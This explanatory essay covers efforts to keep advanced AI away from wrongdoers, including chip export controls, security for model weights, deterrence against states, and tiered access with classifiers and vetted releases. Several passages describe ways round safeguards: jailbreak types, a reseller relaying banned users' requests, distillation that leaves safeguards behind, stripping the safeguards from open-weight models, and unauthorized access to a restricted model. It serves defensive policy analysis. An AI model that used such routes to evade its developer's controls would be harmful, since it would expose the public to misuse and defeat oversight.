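# Keeping powerful AI from wrongdoers: access control, deterrence and the limits of prevention against states

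## Who the wrongdoers are, and what misuse requires

To stop malicious actors from doing serious harm with advanced AI, governments and AI developers restrict access to its ingredients, above all specialised chips and trained models, and decide who may use finished models and for what. They also threaten penalties, harden likely targets and negotiate limits on what states will do. Much of the vocabulary comes from nuclear policy, including "nonproliferation", which means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to new actors, and "deterrence", which means convincing actors that using it would leave them worse off. Hostile states are the hardest to stop because they can own the chips and models that private wrongdoers have to borrow or steal.

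An AI company's ability to stop misuse depends heavily on who owns the system the wrongdoer is using. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, describes two operations that illustrate this. In the spring of 2026 a lone French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the passwords that give software access to a model, which a company can cancel. In Mali, a consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a platform that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the platform kept working because it ran on the customer's own premises with AI models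 installed there.

### What an outsider can hold back

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell hosted access, which lets customers send requests and receive answers over the internet. The developer can then watch for abuse, refuse a request or close an account. With an open-weight model, the developer has published the weights, so people can run the model without an account that the developer could close. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the spread of risk from publishing weights as irreversible. It also describes the safeguards on open-weight models (the measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or block them) as relatively easy to remove. According to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced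 AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), small teams that have the weights can remove these safeguards cheaply.

Making a model is much harder than copying one. It takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the computing bill for a current frontier training run at about $500 million. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. The report's central estimate is that training efficiency triples each year, with a possible range of two to six times. If it triples, the $500 million run would cost about $6 million four years later; if it doubles, about $31 million. The central estimate fits the case of GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Bernardi and colleagues note that two years later another company, Mosaic, claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

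Distillation is a shortcut in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on a strong "teacher" model's answers to a large set of inputs. Researchers do this routinely and legitimately. When a developer does it covertly with another company's model, the student gains part of the teacher's ability, but Anthropic warns that the safeguards do not transfer.

### What counts as misuse

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause serious harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes misuse from other dangers by noting that a person intends the harm and the system may work exactly as designed. Nobody intends the harm in an accident, and in a loss of control the AI system itself acts against the wishes of the people running it.

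Intentional and unintentional harm call for different measures. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists identity checks on customers, disruption of malicious users and stronger security around models as measures against intentional harm, and accountability and the analysis of past failures as measures against unintentional harm. Reducing one kind of harm can make the other more likely. For example, a system that faithfully does what its user wants is a better tool for a user who wants to do something terrible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people give it, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they hold that this conflict is avoidable in principle.

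*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) also counts accidental harm as misuse, which makes sense for a software team looking for weaknesses that users might expose by accident or on purpose. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's intent. That definition covers a criminal with a commercial account, but not a government that builds a model to track its opponents, because the government is then the developer and intends that use. A definition that covers governments therefore can't depend on the developer's intent.

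Intent is also hard to judge from a request. In one case, Anthropic's filter blocked a grant application for work that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. The application described civilian researchers but named a military institute as the host laboratory. Anthropic could not always tell whether such work was legitimate. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation" in The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance*.

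### The classes of actor

Investigators could once guess from the quality of an attack whether an amateur or a state was behind it. Anthropic reports that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal, because AI supplies skills that used to require a team. Anthropic also analyzed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that how well actors orchestrate the AI, rather than how skilled they are, now separates high-risk from low-risk actors. For policy, it is more useful to sort actors by what they need that someone else controls.

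An individual acting alone owns almost nothing that misuse requires. Money is no great obstacle. Kyle Chan observes in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* that several hundred dollars buys access to models that program better than all but the best humans. But the strongest models stay on their developers' servers, so a developer can deny the individual access. Suppliers can also withhold laboratory materials or components that a plot may need. Nobody, however, can take back an open-weight model once the individual has downloaded it.

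Criminal groups have partners and a market in stolen credentials. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective, stole AI keys from the companies they broke into and used those keys to run their next attacks. Another Russian-speaking, financially motivated actor attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt to reach it failed, though stolen keys did give access to models already on sale. Judging by this single case, developers can keep an unreleased model from criminals far better than a released one.

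An armed group that holds territory also has workshops and test ranges, and its members have little fear of arrest. Mint's *Anthropic says Iran, Russia used Claude for weapons research* (2026) reports that actors in Houthi-controlled Yemen used Claude to write missile software and test-fired a guided rocket, although Anthropic had no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. Outsiders cannot send police after such a group, but they can close its accounts and try to intercept chips and missile parts.

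Contractors working for states make it hard to separate public from private actors. Qi Haotian, in the same Brookings collection, objects to a simple division between state and non-state actors because models, cloud services and talent constantly move between them. Anthropic judged with medium confidence that one China-based operation, which wrote official-style briefings on dissidents, was a contractor's work for government clients. Closing a contractor's account interrupts the job, but the client keeps whatever the contractor has delivered, as in Mali, and may hire someone else.

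Some states have budgets, police powers and data on their citizens but depend on foreign AI models. Outsiders can deny them hosted access, chips and newer versions, but the results are mixed. Two units that Anthropic associates with Iranian security agencies held 16 Claude accounts, although the company does not serve Iran. In another country without official access, a reseller routed virologists' requests through infrastructure in the United States. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped to take down the relay, but its operator returned within days under new identities, according to Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* (2026).

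Few states have an AI industry of their own. According to Chan, American and Chinese laboratories make the vast majority of the top models, and the most powerful computing clusters are concentrated in the same two countries. Outsiders can deny such a state only the advantage that foreign models and chips have over its own. That advantage evidently matters. A Chinese municipal cyber police unit used Claude even though domestic models were available, and Anthropic says that Alibaba, a Chinese technology company with which it competes, was responsible for more than 151 million exchanges for distillation between May and July 2026. A domestic developer can also refuse its own government. Mint reports that the Pentagon suspended work with Anthropic when the company would not allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

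These examples over-represent people who chose an American company's hosted service. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* cautions, in discussing the 832 accounts, that Anthropic sees misuse only of its own models and that more sophisticated actors may use open-weight ones to escape monitoring. The public record is probably thinnest for the states best able to run their own models.

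### "Rogue states"

Discussions of hostile governments and dangerous technology often use the term "rogue state", which American officials popularized in the 1990s. American Foreign Relations' *Post–cold War Policy* quotes a 1994 *Foreign Affairs* article in which Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, called Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya "recalcitrant and outlaw states". "Rogue state" came to mean a regime that used terrorism as an instrument of policy and sought weapons of mass destruction, according to the Wilson Center's *"Rogue States" and the United States*.

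Robert Litwak, a former director of nonproliferation at the US National Security Council, attacked the "rogue state" label in a book. The Washington Examiner's review, *Rogue Rage*, quotes him as saying that the phrase is "without standing in international law". He also objected that Washington applied it selectively. In his account, Cuba was listed because of the influence of anti-Castro Cuban-Americans, although it was neither developing weapons of mass destruction nor supporting terrorism. Syria and Pakistan had links to terrorism but were left off because Washington needed their help. The Wilson Center's *"Rogue States" Approach Is Counterproductive, Claims Author of New Book* gives two further objections of his: the label made any policy other than isolation politically difficult, and it set the United States against its allies. The Clinton administration replaced the label with "states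 of concern" in June 2000, but about eighteen months later President George W. Bush was speaking of an "axis of evil".

The old criteria are a poor guide to who misuses AI. Mali's platform used AI against the country's own population, and its designer built it to bypass the court order that Malian law requires for certain records. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented the security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists. None of this involves terrorism abroad or weapons of mass destruction. Russia is a recognised great power with a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and a hacking group linked to its intelligence services used Claude to automate espionage against Ukrainian and European governments. Espionage was not among the criteria either, and many governments that condemn it also practise it. Whether spying counts as serious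 harm depends on what the spy does with the stolen information, but stealing drone technology from a country at war is a strong candidate.

O'Sullivan (2000), in *Replacing the Rogue Rhetoric*, found no objective criteria for calling a state "rogue" and proposed applying the label to certain behaviours rather than to particular regimes. That approach suits AI misuse better because it covers Mali and Russia without requiring anyone to decide what sort of state each is, and a government can see what it would have to stop doing.

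### When misuse pays

A simple inequality shows how the different policies bear on one decision. A calculating actor is tempted to misuse AI when

**s × B > K + p × C**

Here B is the gain from success and s the chance of achieving it. K is the cost of obtaining the capability, p the chance that others identify and punish the actor, and C the actor's loss from that punishment. This is an illustration, not an established model, and its terms have no agreed values.

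| Term | Policies that move it |
|---|---|
| B, the gain | Rewards for restraint, which lower the net gain; backups and repair plans that limit the damage |
| s, the chance of success | Better cyber defence, staff training, models that refuse harmful requests |
| K, the cost of the capability | Chip controls, security for weights, customer checks, barriers to distillation |
| p, the chance of punishment | Account monitoring, tracing of attacks, shared intelligence |
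| C, the punishment | Sanctions, prosecution, retaliation |

Bernardi and colleagues similarly distinguish making a harmful act more difficult from making it more costly, and match the two to deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment in military strategy. Halving s removes half the expected gain however large B is, but a fixed addition to K matters less as B grows, so a control that ruins a fraudster's business may have little effect on a government at war.

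A state that has built an AI industry for commercial reasons has also already paid most of K, so the inequality for its next decision is close to s × B > p × C. Export controls and account checks then have little effect. K may be small for poorer states too, since misuse does not always require the best model. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) says the surveillance cases that Anthropic reported involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models and none of its most powerful ones. Klein told Axios that AI was making such surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. When a government acts against its own citizens, the courts and police on which p normally depends answer to that government, so any real threat of punishment has to come from abroad.

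All five terms are the actor's own estimates, which may be badly wrong. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, stresses that deterrence depends on how the adversary perceives losses, benefits and risks. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, she adds a condition missing from the simple inequality: the adversary must believe that it will escape punishment if it complies. If it expects punishment with probability q even when it abstains, misuse is worthwhile when s × B > K + (p − q) × C, so the threat of punishment deters only to the extent that p exceeds q. When a government expects sanctions whatever it does, p and q are almost equal, and even a severe C will barely restrain it. The rogue label encourages this expectation because, as O'Sullivan observed, it implied that the countries were beyond rehabilitation.

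## Controlling the inputs: chips and model weights

The main attraction of nonproliferation is that withholding the ingredients of AI can work even against a government that expects punishment whatever it does. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out a plan modelled on the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data. They expect great powers to restrain one another mainly by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. They consider terrorists and other "rogue actors" too unpredictable for that, so they argue that governments have to limit what those actors can do.

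| Part of the plan | What it is meant to do | What it copies from weapons control |
|---|---|---|
| Compute security | Track advanced AI chips and keep them from rogue actors | Export controls on enriched uranium and on the precursors of chemical weapons |
| Information security | Prevent the theft or leaking of model weights and research ideas | Secrecy about weapon designs, and vetting of the people who know them |
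| AI security | Make finished models block dangerous requests, and check who the customers are | Companies that synthesise DNA screening orders for known pathogens |

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on each of these measures to catch some of what the others miss, because they don't expect any of them to work perfectly. They treat chips as the most controllable ingredient because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. They also cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the computation used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. This is good evidence that an actor without chips can't build a leading model, but weaker evidence that such an actor can't do harm, since a copied or rented model may be enough.

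### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses sensitive exports, applies US chip controls. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect that January, is a convenient example because it covers one kind of chip and one main destination, China.

The process starts with a list of controlled items. The bureau defines AI chips by performance, so a manufacturer cannot escape the rules by renaming a product. One measure is total processing performance (TPP), a score for how fast a chip computes. Another is memory bandwidth, which is how quickly the chip exchanges data with its memory. The January rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

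A company that wants to export a listed item applies for a licence. Until January the bureau applied a "presumption of denial" to sales of these chips to China, meaning it expected to refuse. It now considers each application on its merits if the exporter meets certain conditions. Exports must not delay orders from American customers, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more capable than the exporter declared.

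Officials then look at the end user, the organisation that will use the chips. Military users are still barred from receiving them. The buyer must check its own customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must list any remote users based in eight countries, including Iran, North Korea and Russia.

The controls also cover resale. A company in a third country that resells American chips to China needs a separate "re-export" licence, which the bureau again presumes it will refuse. The same presumption applies when the buyer is a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad.

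The checks on end users in these rules could help to stop misuse, but the limits on volume and the protection of American supply are meant to preserve the United States' lead over China. Those two measures would make little sense as a defence against terrorists or small hostile states.

### Approved chips and delivered chips

In November 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives published figures on how the bureau had used its discretion. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that companies had asked to send 3.4 million H200 and MI325X chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the bureau approved 879,000, about a quarter. Some 272,000 were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of companies it alleges have Chinese military backing. The Commerce Department points to the national security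 requirements in the January rule. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the official in charge of the bureau had pressed staff to approve sales faster. If they are right, the end-user checks may have been less thorough than the rule suggests.

Few of the approved chips seem to have reached Chinese data centres. None had arrived by May, and in July a Commerce official said there had been very few shipments. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

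Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of its Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, for the quarter that ended on 25 October. If the chips in Hong Kong made up all of those sales, they would have cost $4,000 each, far less than such chips normally sell for, so Nvidia had probably not counted most of them as sales that quarter. On 17 November the company said it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China, without explaining why.

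Export approvals are a poor measure of how many chips a country receives. In this case, China's own government, which wants its companies to use domestic processors, held up more chips than American inspectors are known to have.

### Ways around the controls

Licensing figures also leave out anyone who never applies. A smuggler can hide the real buyer behind a shell company in a country where advanced chips are easy to buy, then send the chips on. Chips can also be diverted after a legitimate sale. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a hypothetical facility in Singapore that imports chips under a valid licence and reroutes them to China. Inspectors could catch this by visiting and checking the chips against the declared inventory, so their plan includes more enforcement officers and cameras that reveal tampering. It also requires proof that chips declared obsolete have gone out of use, because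 chips falsely reported as broken are easy to resell.

The American government tightened its chip export rules for third countries in November 2026. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because of the high risk of diversion, according to a law firm's summary, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt, but their suppliers must report each month. Local governments can help too. Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

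A customer in China can use advanced AI chips without smuggling them in, by renting computing power over the internet from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. For years this was a gap in the US export rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the Bureau of Industry and Security that providing computing capacity fell outside the rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

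The November rule closes part of this gap by regulating what data centres do with the chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. If a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the supplier must resolve the matter before shipping, or the bureau will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a data centre that changes its customers later, even if its present owner had no part in the original sale. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence.

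The threshold equals the computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. By a rough calculation, 750 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about two years to perform the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A customer below the threshold can therefore run existing models or train modest ones, but it can't train a frontier model in any useful time. It could perhaps get around the limit by renting a little from each of several data centres. The rule counts the combined capacity of sites that work together as one system, but separate providers may not know what else a customer is renting.

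The legal basis is also open to challenge. The law firm WilmerHale notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security had previously asked Congress for legal power over remote access, which suggests that it doubted its existing authority. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale sees as a sign of disagreement within the government. Washington's main leverage over a foreign data centre that already has its chips is the threat to refuse it the next generation. That threat matters a great deal to a company that plans to expand, but otherwise has little force.

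### Location checks

Verifying a chip's location would make smuggling harder. Hendrycks and colleagues propose doing this through firmware, the low-level software built into the chip, so manufacturers would not need to redesign the hardware. A computer at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to travel there and back, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most about 300 kilometres away.

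A smuggled chip can seem further away than it is by delaying its reply, but it cannot seem closer. Several landmarks could place it to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough, according to the paper, to identify the country. This would work well for distinguishing Germany from China, but badly for distinguishing Singapore from Malaysia, which are separated only by a narrow strait.

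The check also depends on the chip's identity being hard to fake. A chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and a smuggler who extracted the key could leave a cheap computer near the landmark to answer in the chip's place. The proposal therefore includes seals and sensors that disable a chip if someone opens it. Chips might also need regular permission from a trusted authority to keep working. They might connect only to approved chips, which would make it hard to assemble a large cluster in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues present these measures as a way to reduce the number of usable smuggled chips and to support ordinary inspections.

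Location checks do nothing about renting, because the rented chip is where it is supposed to be. They may also put off honest customers, such as foreign governments, which will hesitate to build their hospitals' or banks' AI services on chips that someone in another country can switch off.

### How far chips resemble enriched uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. The comparison holds up well on supply, since both are scarce and hard to make. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) finds that chips are in one respect easier to control, because each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Chipmakers can also build locks and location checks into their products, which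 nobody can do with uranium.

AI chips are much less like enriched uranium in how they are used. Enriched uranium has a few civilian uses, mostly in reactors, and a small number of licensed customers. Companies in almost every industry use AI chips, so inspectors have to find a few dangerous users among many harmless ones running the same hardware in the same kind of building. Whether a cluster is dangerous depends on the software it runs, which can change overnight.

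Physics fixes roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, but the number of chips needed for a given AI ability falls as training methods improve. If training efficiency triples every year, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates, then in two years 750 chips will do the work of 6,750 today, even if chips get no faster. A limit on chips that blocks a dangerous ability now would have to keep shrinking to stay effective, and would restrict more and more ordinary businesses as it shrank.

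Discovering better methods doesn't require many chips, either. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half of the innovations had been developed with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s are about 1% of the November threshold, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes far more computing power. Chip controls can therefore slow the development of better methods without preventing it.

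Nuclear controls also rest on a bargain that chip controls lack, in which countries that accept inspections get access to civilian nuclear technology. Belfield proposes a similar bargain for AI, a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only countries that regulate advanced AI to an agreed standard could import the best chips. An international registry would list each chip, and inspectors would carry out random audits. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also hope that China will guard its own chips against theft and diversion, since it has as much to fear from terrorists as the United States does. They point out that the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed.

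Current American policy makes such cooperation harder. Katten describes Chinese companies as the main target of the November rule, and China's Ministry of Commerce responded by promising countermeasures. A government may have good reasons both to keep chips from China and to seek China's help in keeping them from terrorists, but restricting China's access makes it harder to ask for that help.

### Are chip controls worth the cost?

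The case for chip controls is strongest for the largest training runs. Belfield projects that by 2030 a leading run could need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Nobody can smuggle that many chips or hide a project of that size. A country without its own chip industry would need the suppliers' consent, and a country with one would still be at a disadvantage while its chips were worse. The 3.4 million chips sought for China suggest that Chinese companies still see a large disadvantage in relying on domestic ones, though applicants may have asked for more than they needed because they expected to get less.

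Estimates of the cost to American companies differ. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by Jefferies, an investment bank, that the November rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were already waiting for the chips. Both could be right at different times, since Nvidia can replace lost Chinese sales during a shortage but will find that harder once supply catches up.

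Critics also argue that controls encourage the target country to build its own chip industry. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, made this case for years, though his company had an obvious interest in it. Controls do give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. But when Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing restricted imports anyway, so loosening the controls did not end China's drive for self-sufficiency. The original controls may have started or strengthened that drive, and it is hard to know what China would have done without them, but lifting them now would probably not reverse it.

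Whether chip controls are worthwhile depends on their purpose. They can plausibly keep a state with no chip industry from training a frontier model, and they can delay China. They do little to hinder a state that wants to spy on its own citizens with an existing model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

### Why stolen weights are gone for good

Stealing a model's weights lets an attacker skip the training run, and with it most of the need for chips. The developer may never learn of the theft, because copying a file doesn't leave a gap in the inventory as stealing a container of uranium would. Even if the developer does find out, it has no way to find or delete every copy. Unlike chips, which wear out and need spare parts, weights can be copied perfectly forever, although they lose some of their value as newer models overtake them.

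Besides hackers, developers face threats from insiders. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a researcher at an American company who makes a return visit to a rival country and comes under pressure from officials there to reveal confidential research ideas before leaving. Others may leak weights because they believe that everyone should have access to the technology. The paper recommends giving weights only to employees who need them, vetting staff more thoroughly and having intelligence agencies share what they know about attackers. More unusually, it suggests that developers announce that they have placed hidden backdoors in their weights. A thief could not be sure whether this was true, and might hesitate to rely on the stolen model for anything important.

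RAND, an American research institute, grades security against theft from SL1 to SL5. As Belfield summarises it, a company at SL3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. SL4 and SL5 concern attacks by capable states, and he thinks companies may need help from their own country's intelligence agencies to reach them. In September 2024 he wrote that no company had yet reached SL3. Developers have had two years to improve since then, and the criminals who tried to reach Anthropic's unreleased model in 2026 failed. But a state intelligence service can spend years on one target and recruit someone inside it.

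The more recent *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), based on consultations with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, describes threats from states as beyond what any company can handle alone. The experts ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important priority, which suggests they doubted that technical defences would keep states out.

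Two technical measures are also among the ten most important priorities. "Confidential computing" keeps weights inside a protected part of the hardware while the model runs, so that even someone who controls the server can't read them. A tamper-proof weight module would be a dedicated device for holding the weights, which engineers have yet to design and build. Some of the report's contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from several of the recommendations. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The rankings are still opinions and do not measure how secure any company is.

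Hendrycks and colleagues call "superpower-proof" security implausible and aim only to withstand well-resourced terrorist groups and ideological insiders. They argue that closing every route to a superpower's spies could take years and would drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. At most of these companies, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals. They also argue that publishing dangerous weights may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists could obtain published weights.

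This is convincing for bioterrorism, since a state that steals a valuable model has a strong reason to keep it to itself. It is less convincing when the feared misuse is by the state, because a government that steals a model for espionage or repression can do the harm without sharing it. The proposal is also unclear about countries such as North Korea, which is not a superpower but has much better hackers than any terrorist group, so security that stops terrorists might not stop its hackers.

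American export law does little to fill the gap. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration created an export category for the weights of certain advanced models, as part of a broader rule that the next administration chose not to enforce. The November 2026 rule removed the category, Morrison Foerster reports. Keeping it could have given officials some control over companies that deliberately transfer weights abroad, though it would not have stopped theft.

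Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publicly releasing the weights of models that match expert virologists, following the precedent of the treaty against biological weapons. Governments would have to agree on how to test for that level of ability, and to test models before release. Every country with a developer able to build such a model would also have to join, because a single release would make the model available everywhere.

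## Controlling who may use a model

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can decide who uses the model and for what. It can stop a wrongdoer at several stages, from sign-up to account closure. The checks at each stage use different information, so a user who gets past one may still fail another.

| Layer | What the developer can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Region ban | The country a connection or payment seems to come from | A reseller in a permitted country |
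| Identity and ownership checks | Personal documents, company records, shareholders | A front company, or the client behind a contractor |
| Tiers for vetted users | What an organisation does and why it wants a stronger model | What its staff and suppliers do with the access later |
| Refusals and classifiers | The text of a request and of the answer | The purpose of a request that looks ordinary |
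| Monitoring | Patterns across many requests and accounts | Work split between several companies' models |
| Account ban | The accounts of a known offender | The same person under a new name |

### From sign-up to account ban

Region bans are easy to impose and apply to everyone. Anthropic prohibits the use of its products from within China, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. But because region bans depend on where a user appears to be, they would admit a Chinese intelligence officer posted to London and block an American tourist in Shanghai. Resellers can also get around them, as one did by routing virologists' requests through the United States.

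Identity and ownership checks examine the customer instead of the connection. They should work well against a foreign company's subsidiary, whose owner appears in public records, but they work less well against a contractor for a security service, whose papers may be genuine without naming the client.

Once a user has an account, safeguards act on each request. Developers train the model to decline dangerous requests, and they add classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block the harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company set the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a powerful model that it released publicly in June 2026. The classifiers block cybersecurity requests that are plainly harmful, such as asking for a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as asking the model to look for vulnerabilities, which attackers and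 defenders both do. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests.

The margin exists because people find jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. A minor jailbreak gets the user only into the margin, where the answers are unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune. It aims to make universal jailbreaks so hard to develop that few people succeed, and to catch those who do.

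Catching attackers depends on monitoring, because a classifier that judges one exchange at a time can't detect a plan that unfolds over a week. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that its staff can study jailbreaks and shut down attacks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If they find an attacker, they can close the account. This seldom stops a determined person for good, but each ban makes them pay for another identity and start again.

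### Restricted release: Mythos and Astra

A developer can vet users before giving them access to its most dangerous models, rather than afterwards as is usual. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to a limited number of companies through Project Glasswing so that they could fix important software before attackers found the same flaws.

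Two months later Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share one underlying model. Anyone could buy Fable, which had strong safeguards, while Mythos went to trusted Glasswing partners with fewer. Fable's safeguards were therefore the barrier between the public and the full cyber abilities of Mythos.

By November organisations could apply for Mythos through two schemes, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Applicants essentially have to show that their work needs abilities that Fable blocks, such as penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's consent. On 30 November Anthropic extended the offer to verified security teams in American government (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders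 can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). Business customers outside the schemes have narrower access to Mythos, through a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they have been fixed.

The restriction on Mythos probably puts attackers without it at a real disadvantage against well-defended software, but at little disadvantage against poorly defended software. Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 vulnerabilities that researchers had already published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5, a cheaper model, found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. That gap is fairly small, although the models may have seen some of these flaws in training. But a security firm that Anthropic didn't name reported that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

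Anthropic's vetting of companies for access to Mythos Preview did not stop a group that never applied. Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes a handful of people in a private online forum who got into the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. One of them was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, and the group guessed where to find the model using information that hackers had taken from another company (Fortune, 2026). They used the model regularly but reportedly not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

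The other reported failure was a disagreement about who deserved access. The White House told Axios that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organisation directly linked to China's ruling party. heise online's *Anthropic*, citing Wired, identifies the organisation as SK Telecom, a large South Korean phone company, and describes the ties as alleged. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic says it withdrew the access without any threat from the government. Either Anthropic had missed something that American intelligence knew, or a company in an allied country lost a valuable defensive tool over a false suspicion it may have had no chance to answer.

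At the American government's request, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in June 2026, having shared their names with the government. In September it classed a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, as its first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Axios reported that month that OpenAI would limit Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Everyone else got a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would widen access to the less restricted version through its Daybreak programme. Like Anthropic, OpenAI sells one model with different safeguards for different customers, which lets it earn money from the public while keeping the most dangerous functions for a few.

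### The directive of 12 June 2026

That arrangement depends on the safeguards holding. Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the American government decided that they had not held.

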